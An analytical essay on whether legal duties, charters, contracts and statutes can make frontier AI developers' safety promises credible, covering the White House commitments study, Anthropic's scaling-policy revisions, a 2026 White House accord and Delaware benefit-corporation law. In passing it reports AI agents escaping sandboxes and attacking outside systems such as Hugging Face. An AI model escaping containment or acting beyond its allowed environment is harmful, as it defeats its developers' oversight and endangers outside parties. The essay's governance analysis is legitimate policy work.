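# Can legal duties on AI developers replace regulation in making self-governance credible?

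## Promises, legal duties and regulation: what is being compared

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, largely practise self-governance on risk, meaning that they set, apply and check their own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others write plans for testing their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for responding when a test finds one. The usual alternative is regulation, in which rules carry public authority and a body with the power to inspect, order and punish applies them. Legal duties fall between the two. They are obligations that someone can ask a court or public authority to enforce. Since 2025, several such duties have begun to apply to AI developers' safety promises. Whether they can do a regulator's work depends on details that are often lost when a promise is described only as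 a "commitment".

### One promise in five forms

A company might promise not to release a model that fails its safety tests. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, made a version of this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would define themselves, with input from governments and others.

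The weakest form of promise is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a web page that describes how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. Such a plan is called a safety framework, and OpenAI can rewrite its own. A false statement in one may still break other laws, such as those against deceiving investors.

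A company can also put the promise in its charter. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests, and left a nonprofit in control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and that nonprofit, records a clause in the new corporation's charter. On safety and security issues, the clause allows directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. This differs from a promise not to release a model that fails a test, because it limits only the reasons on which directors may act. A director who honestly believes that releasing such a model serves the mission can still vote for it.

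A contract can come closer to the original promise. The memorandum provides for a contract between the corporation and the nonprofit that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so on this point the contract goes further than the web page. But the committee may choose not to use this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". The coalition welcomed this, but noted that the public does not know when the committee acted or why.

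California's SB 53, a statute that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and exposes them to penalties if they depart from it. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with the Frontier Governance Framework. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. The new document lacks the older pledge to stop further development once a model reaches critical capabilities, and it largely covers models that OpenAI deploys outside the company. The Preparedness Framework has OpenAI working with third parties on evaluations, whereas under the newer document it "may solicit and obtain input". The coalition is not neutral, but that wording supports its finding at least on outside testing. Weaker commitments would also be expected under the statute, because a company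 that can be fined for breaking its plan has a reason to promise less in it.

It was also unclear at first what would draw a fine. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties could run into the millions of dollars if the state investigated and the allegations proved accurate. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. At that date this was an untested duty, meaning a legal duty that no court or authority has applied to the conduct in question.

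A regulator's order is the strongest form. An agency reviews the tests or runs its own, decides whether the model has failed, and forbids the release if it has. American drug law works roughly this way, since a manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. No American agency has general power of this kind over AI models.

### Why outsiders doubt a promise that the company means

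A promise is credible when outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so is against the company's interests. Economists call the difficulty of making such a promise a commitment problem, and it can arise even when the company is sincere. Suppose that in January a company promises to hold back any model that fails its tests. The promise requires no immediate sacrifice and earns some trust from customers, staff and governments. In June a model fails. By then the company has paid to train the model, its investors are waiting, and it has already had much of the benefit of the promise, so releasing the model looks far more attractive than it did in January. Outsiders can foresee this as well as the company can, so they trust the promise less from the start.

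Competition makes the decision in June harder. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a company that delays loses customers as well as time. The delay also achieves less, because the dangerous capability will reach the public anyway, and this gives even a company that cares only about safety a reason to go ahead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the strong conclusion that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement, even if they want to.

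Anthropic provides the clearest example. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched more capable models with stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Part of an executive's explanation, reported by Semafor, was that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

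Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account when it announced the new version. In May 2025 it had activated its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, on its own and at reasonable cost. But some measures at the higher levels might be impossible without collective action, and Anthropic cited a RAND report describing security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company also pointed to inconclusive tests and an anti-regulatory political climate.

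Anthropic kept the part of its promise that it could manage and withdrew the part that it expected to find very hard to keep. A commitment problem would produce this result, but so would an honest discovery that the promise was badly designed, and Anthropic says it rejected the option of defining the higher levels so that compliance would be easy. An outsider reading the revised policy cannot tell which of these happened, and that is a large part of why a freely revisable promise is hard to rely on, even when the company revises it in good faith.

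Companies sometimes hold back even when doing so puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They wanted shared limits on AI capability, so that cautious developers would not fall behind. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post named nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. OpenAI paused after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. Stopping after an alarming incident is some evidence of restraint, though weaker than stopping on a test result alone.

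### Six questions to ask of any promise

Whether a promise overcomes this problem depends on its terms and on who backs it. Both can be assessed with six questions, whatever legal form the promise takes.

1. What exactly does the company promise? Anthropic's original wording was that its system of safety levels "implicitly" required a pause, which left room for argument from the start. The company later found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet those tests could not establish that the risk was high. A promise to act on a failed test needs a test that a model can clearly fail.

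2. Who can enforce it? Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, and without it a person with a perfectly good argument gets no hearing. American courts usually ask a private plaintiff to show an injury of their own, which someone worried about a future catastrophe does not yet have. Under the California memorandum, disputes between the Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The document gives no express right to sue to users, employees or the public. Much therefore depends on whether one elected official chooses to act.

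3. Who would find out about a breach? Sometimes the company itself does not know. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concluded that future commitments need mechanisms for public verification if they are to influence companies in a meaningful way.

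4. What does a breach cost? The answer includes lost reputation and departing staff as well as fines, and it means little until one sets it beside the gain. Penalties in the millions would trouble a small firm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

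5. Who can change or drop the promise? Anthropic can revise its own policy, and often does: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition, advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice gives an official time to object, which is less than a veto. The memorandum itself is firmer, since it ends only if both parties agree in writing. Public rules can vanish too. A 2023 presidential order required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the federal government, and the next administration revoked it.

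6. Does it bind competitors? A charter or a contract binds the company that adopts it and leaves its rivals free. A statute can cover every developer within its reach, which is one reason a company might come to want one. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, having lobbied against SB 53 the year before, now believed that the law should go further. One expert suggested that this might also help OpenAI keep its lead by putting an obstacle in front of competitors. Both motives can be real, and a rule that binds everyone may still weigh most on the smallest.

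### Three answers, and two meanings of "replace"

One answer is that self-governance is enough. The best argument for this view is that developers understand their models better than any official does and can change their rules as fast as the technology changes. Anthropic's experience lends this some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, though no statute required them to. The White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump described as "morally binding", also relies on self-policing. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord's framework "in many ways a positive step" but said that other questions in frontier AI governance remained open.

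Another answer is that legal duties can make self-governance sufficient. Developers would still write the detailed rules, since they have the knowledge to do so, but they could no longer abandon them when they become expensive. Courts and attorneys general already exist, so nobody has to design a new agency or wait for Congress to fund one.

The remaining answer is that only public regulation will work. The best argument for it is that a duty on one company leaves that company exposed to its rivals, whereas a common rule, with inspectors to detect cheating, removes much of the advantage of breaking it. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.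 Two former OpenAI directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), had already stated their view in the title of *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates several systems of AI governance on six dimensions. It marks the laboratories' voluntary commitments "failing" on four of them and the FDA's oversight of medical AI "failing" on none. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and regulators are more familiar with medical devices than with general-purpose models.

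People who disagree on this question are sometimes arguing about different things. A legal duty is a substitute for regulation if it makes promises credible where no regulator exists, so it has to deal with detection, punishment and competition by itself. It is a complement if it makes a regulator's work easier or covers ground that the regulator leaves open. It is much easier to argue that legal duties are complements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks, and traces SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act in part to those documents. Voluntary plans gave legislators something to build on, but this doesn't show that companies would have kept to the plans without legislation.

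A statute that enforces a company's own plan falls between substitute and complement. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summed up SB 53 in Fortune as a demand to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". An official can seek penalties against a developer that breaks its plan, as a regulator could, but the developer decides how much to promise and can promise less later if it does so openly. Competitors are under the same statute but write their own plans, so on Johnston's reading, a rival that writes a weaker plan and keeps to it has broken no law.

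## Checking a voluntary commitment

Because a voluntary commitment carries no penalty of its own, much of its force depends on whether outsiders can tell that a company has broken it. The wording is often too loose for them to tell. In July 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from leading AI companies in a three-page document. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard their model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy) and to work on "protecting children". The document set no standard for how much of any of these was enough.

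### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned this document into a scoring rubric. Sixteen companies had signed by then: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications showed that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise.

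Two of the researchers independently made all 480 judgements, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole group settled the cases where the two differed. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. The two scorers agreed 76% of the time, and the researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. When wording is this ambiguous, a company can easily find a reading that suits it.

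On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

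Companies earned some of their marks for things they already had a commercial reason to do. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, which also helps to sell them. None satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand the technology, which has no such obvious reward. The scores therefore cannot show that the promises changed any company's behaviour, and Wang and colleagues wanted companies to report whether they had done anything they would not have done anyway.

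### One indicator, from wording to score

The commitment on model weights shows how the method works and where it goes wrong. The White House text includes a commitment to "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The researchers treated this as one indicator and looked for a public document from each company showing that it restricted access this way.

OpenAI scored 1 because it had described an internal service called AccessManager, which controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic discussed tools for managing access as part of the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but scored 0 because it did not specifically mention restricting access to the weights. Amazon also scored 0 because the researchers found no relevant evidence.

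Anthropic's zero reflects a missing sentence in a policy document and does not show that the company let any employee copy its models. Amazon's may only mean that it didn't disclose what it does. The researchers acknowledge this as the study's main limit, since a zero can mean either that a company did not do something or that it did not disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and they have a legitimate reason to say little about security. The researchers reply that at least one company met every indicator under this commitment, so the others could probably disclose more without helping a thief. That seems right for disclosing that a restriction exists, but it is less convincing for disclosing how well the restriction works, which is what one would most like to know.

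A score can also overstate a company's security. OpenAI's score of 1 rests on its own description of its AccessManager system, which the research team did not test. A company with poor security would score well if it described its security as excellent.

It is also hard to score a company to which a promise barely applies. Palantir, a data-analysis company, signed the commitments but was not, as far as the researchers knew, a frontier developer. It gets zero for weight security in the headline average of 17%, but full marks by default in the detailed score tables, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero instead of 11. Similar defaults contributed to the study's highest average, 92% for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated images and audio. Anthropic received all four points because it made no models that generated images or audio. The eight companies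 that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Each of the study's three recommendations addresses one of these difficulties. Commitments should be precise, stating both the goal and what would count as evidence of reaching it. They should be targeted, so that companies do not promise to protect things they do not have. They should also be publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing in which each company lists what it did for each promise. Anthropic already kept a web page that matched its promises to its actions, and the researchers recommended that other companies do the same. Such a page is still a company's own account, and companies can judge themselves too generously. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, towards its commitments without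 specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

### Promises that change

A score describes one moment, and the wording it is based on may change. The White House commitments changed between July and September 2023. The July version covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and everything else then released, so a company whose best model lagged behind GPT-4 had promised very little. The September version strengthened the promise by covering models more powerful than the company's own best, so it applied to weaker developers too. Anyone checking a commitment therefore needs to compare versions before deciding that a change weakened it.

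Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to classify. It dropped the company's pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also set out a roadmap of safety work, which it described as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

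If we apply the White House study's yes-or-no method to Anthropic's 2023 policy, the important question is whether the company paused when its safeguards fell behind. An outsider would have struggled to answer that, because it depended on tests that were often inconclusive. The new policy promises less but is much easier to verify, since an outsider can check whether a report appeared on time and whether the company graded itself against its roadmap. However, a company could do both and still release a dangerous model.

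Anthropic can fairly reply that keeping a modest promise is better than making an ambitious one it expects to break. The critics' case rests on when companies conclude that they are likely to break a promise. Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written a year before Anthropic's revision, that companies often make bold ethical commitments under public scrutiny and quietly retreat from them when market conditions shift. His example was Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Anthropic announced its change openly and argued for it at length. But competition was again among the reasons, and a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing.

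Losing a fixed threshold has another drawback. When a company crosses a threshold named in its policy, staff, journalists and officials can ask why it has not stopped. Without one, regular risk reports may describe a slightly more dangerous model each time, and none may mark the point at which the company should have acted.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 show that a firm deadline can get companies to act. The signatories pledged to hold back models whose risks they could not contain, and to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several published frameworks around the time of that summit. Wildeford listed new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI and the Emirati AI company G42, along with updates from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He took these as a sign that the industry was serious about its commitments.

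xAI's document, however, was a draft, and the company said that it would issue a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May 2025 without one. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, pointed out the lapse, and xAI published its finished framework in August. Noticing this breach required only a calendar, whereas a broken promise about access to model weights might never come to light. Yet quick detection did not give anyone a means of making xAI publish sooner.

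### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior figures from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached systems outside their test environments.

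It is about a page long and describes "four layers of controls and audits". A company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check again. An independent board committee is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems.

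The accord has mixed results on the six questions from the previous section. Its promises are vaguer than the Seoul commitments. It contains no threshold and no test that a model can fail, and it does not oblige a company to hold a model back. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as planned.

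The accord also asks each company to "empower" its internal team. The 2023 commitments similarly spoke of "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count. They required a named team and evidence that the company gave it adequate resources or the authority to act. Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, met that standard. On the day the new accord was signed, as Basu noted, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the company's models hacked other organisations, and that executives had disregarded those concerns. If that report is accurate, OpenAI had staff who saw the problem but lacked the power to make the company act on it. A promise to "empower" a team addresses this weakness, but the accord provides no way to check whether a company has kept it.

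Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump's phrase "morally binding" creates no legal duty, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses and is therefore the most natural agency to pursue a company that breaks a public promise. Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. That argument is difficult to reconcile with the accord's requirement for outside auditors.

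The government does have a task force that follows the matter, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies that want the administration's goodwill may take the warning seriously, but it does not turn the accord's pledges into legal duties.

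The accord improves on the 2023 commitments most clearly in detection. Those commitments included no mechanism for monitoring, whereas under the accord an outside auditor is supposed to examine each company. How much the auditors find will depend partly on how companies choose them and what access they get. But the findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them, so an investor or a legislator may know that an audit took place without learning its result.

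A company that breaches the accord faces only embarrassment and whatever the administration chooses to do. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they will have a large part in writing the standards they must follow. Nothing in the four layers would stop a company from leaving. The accord binds only its six signatories. None of them is based outside the United States, and Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

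In early December the companies and the task force agreed on dates, which the September text lacked. The first two columns below follow the White House statement as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column applies the kind of yes-or-no test that the 2023 commitments needed.

| Deadline | What each company pledged | What an outsider could establish |
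| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, though not whether executives listen to it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | What the roadmap contains, since the pledge is to announce it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Little, unless the company publishes the standards |
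| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting, though a company that aimed and failed would have kept its word |

These promises are better than those of 2023. Most are specific, and a reader can easily check at least two in the first week of January. However, they cover how oversight is set up and leave out its results. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before an auditor had examined any model.

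### What voluntary commitments do well

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of this and still think them worth having, partly because they can be faster than legislation. The accord's dates all fall within about four months of its signing, while Congress, as Duball reported, was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical change and the difficulty of reaching consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. When proposals go out of date before Congress acts on them, voluntary commitments are one way around the delay.

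But signing a commitment is easier than carrying it out. By the end of 2024, the 15 companies that made the first White House commitments had had at least 15 months to fulfill them. The original seven could show evidence for 69% of the indicators on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 could show it for 45%. Some of the shortfall must be undisclosed work, but companies that wanted credit for such work had more than a year to document it.

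Flexibility is a second reason, and Wildeford argues for it well. Legislators would be using new safeguards to regulate harms that researchers do not yet understand, and bad rules can be very hard to remove. He cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, which was meant to protect the environment but whose reviews have held up clean-energy projects for years. A voluntary plan can change in a week, but the company decides which way it changes. Anthropic needed no outside approval to drop the pause, nor did Google to return to weapons work. Flexibility would be a stronger argument if companies needed outside approval to weaken a promise but not to strengthen one.

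Wildeford also argues that voluntary commitments carry an implicit threat, because a company that backslides risks public outrage and government action. He adds that this works only if governments and the public pay attention. It also requires a government that might plausibly act. The accord states that its measures may one day become law, and Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executives of Anthropic and Meta, both called it "a start". But Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to Basu, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. A company deciding in early 2027 whether to honour an expensive part of the accord would have little reason to fear that breaking it would lead to a federal law.

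AI developers are still signing new voluntary commitments. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the document lacked a means of enforcement.

The strongest defence of voluntary commitments is that they serve as trials. Companies try a practice, learn whether it works, and give legislators something tested to put into law. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before those practices became the basis of federal rules. Once a practice is common, courts may also treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do. The record supports the defence on this point, since the early safety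 frameworks supplied material for SB 53 and similar laws.

However, a trial is useful to others only if its results are available, so the secrecy that Wang and her colleagues encountered is also a problem for legislators. A legislator who wants to know whether every developer could run a programme to detect insider threats learns almost nothing from a study in which most companies scored zero for lack of published evidence. The programmes may be impractical, or they may be widespread but undisclosed. Time is another constraint. Aviation had decades to turn practice into law, and Wildeford doubts that AI will allow as long. He also notes that industries usually improve their rules after accidents. A dam collapse in 1911, for example, killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. But a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody alive to improve the rules.

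Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments and scored 73%, fourth among the 16 companies. Its paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft wants governments to build on standards and practices already emerging in the industry while keeping authority over the requirements. The companies' voluntary practices would then be a starting point for the rules, and they could serve that purpose even if no one trusted the companies to keep their promises.

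## Checking duties in a company's charter: benefit corporations and mission trustees

A company can quickly rewrite a voluntary commitment. Its charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and how its owners control it, is harder to change, and directors who ignore it can be sued. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors already have a legal duty to consider more than profit. How far outsiders can rely on that duty depends on what the statute requires of directors and who can sue them for breaching it.

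### What Delaware law asks of directors

The duty comes from the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a short part of the state's corporate law. It requires a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than its stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share offering, states the company's benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. That is specific enough for the statute, but it rules out very little. A director could cite it to justify holding back a risky model, or to justify releasing one by arguing that a responsible developer needs revenue to stay at the frontier.

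In running the company, directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. The statute assigns no weights to the three, so it does not rank safety above revenue when the two conflict.

The law also protects the directors' judgement. To prove a breach of the duty, a plaintiff has to show that the directors did not look into the matter, had a personal conflict of interest, or made a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict.

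Even a director who loses in court will rarely have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal or bad-faith ones. Under the benefit-corporation rules, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance competing interests properly is not considered disloyal or in bad faith, unless the charter says otherwise.

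At least every two years, a benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, supplies the facts and assesses the company's success. The statute lets the company decide whether its charter or bylaws should require more, such as publication or certification by an outside body. Two years is also a long time between reports when AI developers' safety plans can change every few months.

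Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. For an unlisted company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation reported for OpenAI in 2026, 2% is about $28 billion. The threshold is far lower for a listed company such as Anthropic. Its shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so about 22,500 of them would meet the $2 million threshold.

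Anthropic's stock market listing therefore gave many investors shut out by the 2% rule a way to sue. A pension fund or a charity worried about AI safety could now buy a qualifying stake. To sue on the company's behalf, as shareholders usually do when they challenge directors' decisions, it would also need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision.

### Why the public cannot sue

Although the public is supposed to benefit, two parts of the statute prevent it from suing. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct, so members of the public have no right that a director could breach. The ownership threshold also limits suits to substantial stockholders. This part of the code gives Delaware's attorney general no role in enforcing the balance.

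This rule is sensible because Anthropic's stated benefit extends to all of humanity, and a company that owed everyone an enforceable duty could face a lawsuit over almost any decision. But the rule has a serious drawback when the harm falls mainly on outsiders. Suppose a benefit corporation's directors release a model after it fails a test for helping people make biological weapons. A biosecurity researcher who thinks this reckless cannot sue, but a pension fund with $2 million of stock can if the company is listed. The directors will answer that they read the test results, heard from the safety team, discussed the risk to the public and decided that the model's benefits outweighed it. If the minutes support this account and no director had a conflict, the fund will probably lose, even if the judge would have voted against the release.

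### What the courts have decided

The clearest ruling so far concerned MPower Financing, a lender and Delaware benefit corporation. Short of cash in early 2025, it accepted financing from two existing lenders that let them raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that directors selling control of a company must seek the best price for stockholders, as Delaware's 1986 *Revlon* decision requires of ordinary corporations.

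On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, dismissed the case, *Drakes Landing*. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the court found the *Revlon* duty inconsistent with the duty to balance. The stockholders conceded that the committee of directors who approved the deal was independent. They complained only about the price and did not argue that the committee had neglected the public benefit or the people the deal affected. The directors' statutory protection therefore applied, and the claims failed. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes this as the first Chancery decision to address the balancing test in a change of control.

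The court left open whether it might examine such deals more closely in future, by asking if the directors' balance fell outside a reasonable range. But it did not enforce the balancing duty, and the plaintiffs had wanted the directors to give more weight to stockholders' money. Greco and Guarnera cite no case in which a court made directors give more weight to a public benefit. Weil, another law firm, wrote after the ruling that Delaware case law on these directors' duties "has remained scarce". An obscure case may exist, but judging by the published commentary, no court has tested whether the duty can make directors give more weight to a public benefit, which is the use that matters for AI safety.

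*Drakes Landing* makes the law more useful for protecting directors. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only as a means to long-term value for stockholders. A benefit corporation's directors can give those interests weight of their own, so a director who votes to hold back a lucrative but dangerous model has a good defense against angry investors. But the law doesn't require that restraint. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. This is good legal advice, but it also suggests how a board could comply with the duty without changing any decision.

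The company can also give up its benefit-corporation status through the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, since the benefit-corporation rules set no special vote for doing so. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter requires more. The board's membership therefore matters more than the wording of the duty.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

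Anthropic tried to address this by changing who elects its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a structure meant to give directors the "requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public benefit. The trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. It holds a special class of shares, Class T, which carry no claim on profits and mainly give the trust the power to elect and remove certain directors.

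In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, set out its original terms. The trustees would choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. They also receive advance notice of certain important board actions and can request information from the company, though it may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information. This allows better detection than the benefit-corporation statute does, because trustees need not wait two years for the board's statement about itself.

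By 2026 the board had grown to seven seats. Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February, and that the share offering in November left this right in place. Stockholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, but a single Class F share, created for the offering and held by a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of that vote. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch's account of the filing, a committee of the board can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, the "designated" seat, and send the decision to a vote of employees.

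| Seats | Who chooses | Who can interfere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Stockholders in a general vote, with 50.1% held by the founders' company | If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their share follows the votes of ordinary stockholders |
| Three | The trust | Nobody directly, while the trust exists |
| One (the designated seat) | The trust | A board committee can refuse the choice and put it to employees; the same applies if the trust removes this director without cause |

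The trust can therefore be certain of filling only three seats by itself, the same number as the founders can fill. In October 2026 it did not have a working majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the charter in force before the offering, lists three directors chosen by the trust, three others and an empty seat that was the trust's to fill. Under that charter, the chief executive could break a tie, so leaving the seat vacant gave up much of the power Anthropic created the trust to hold.

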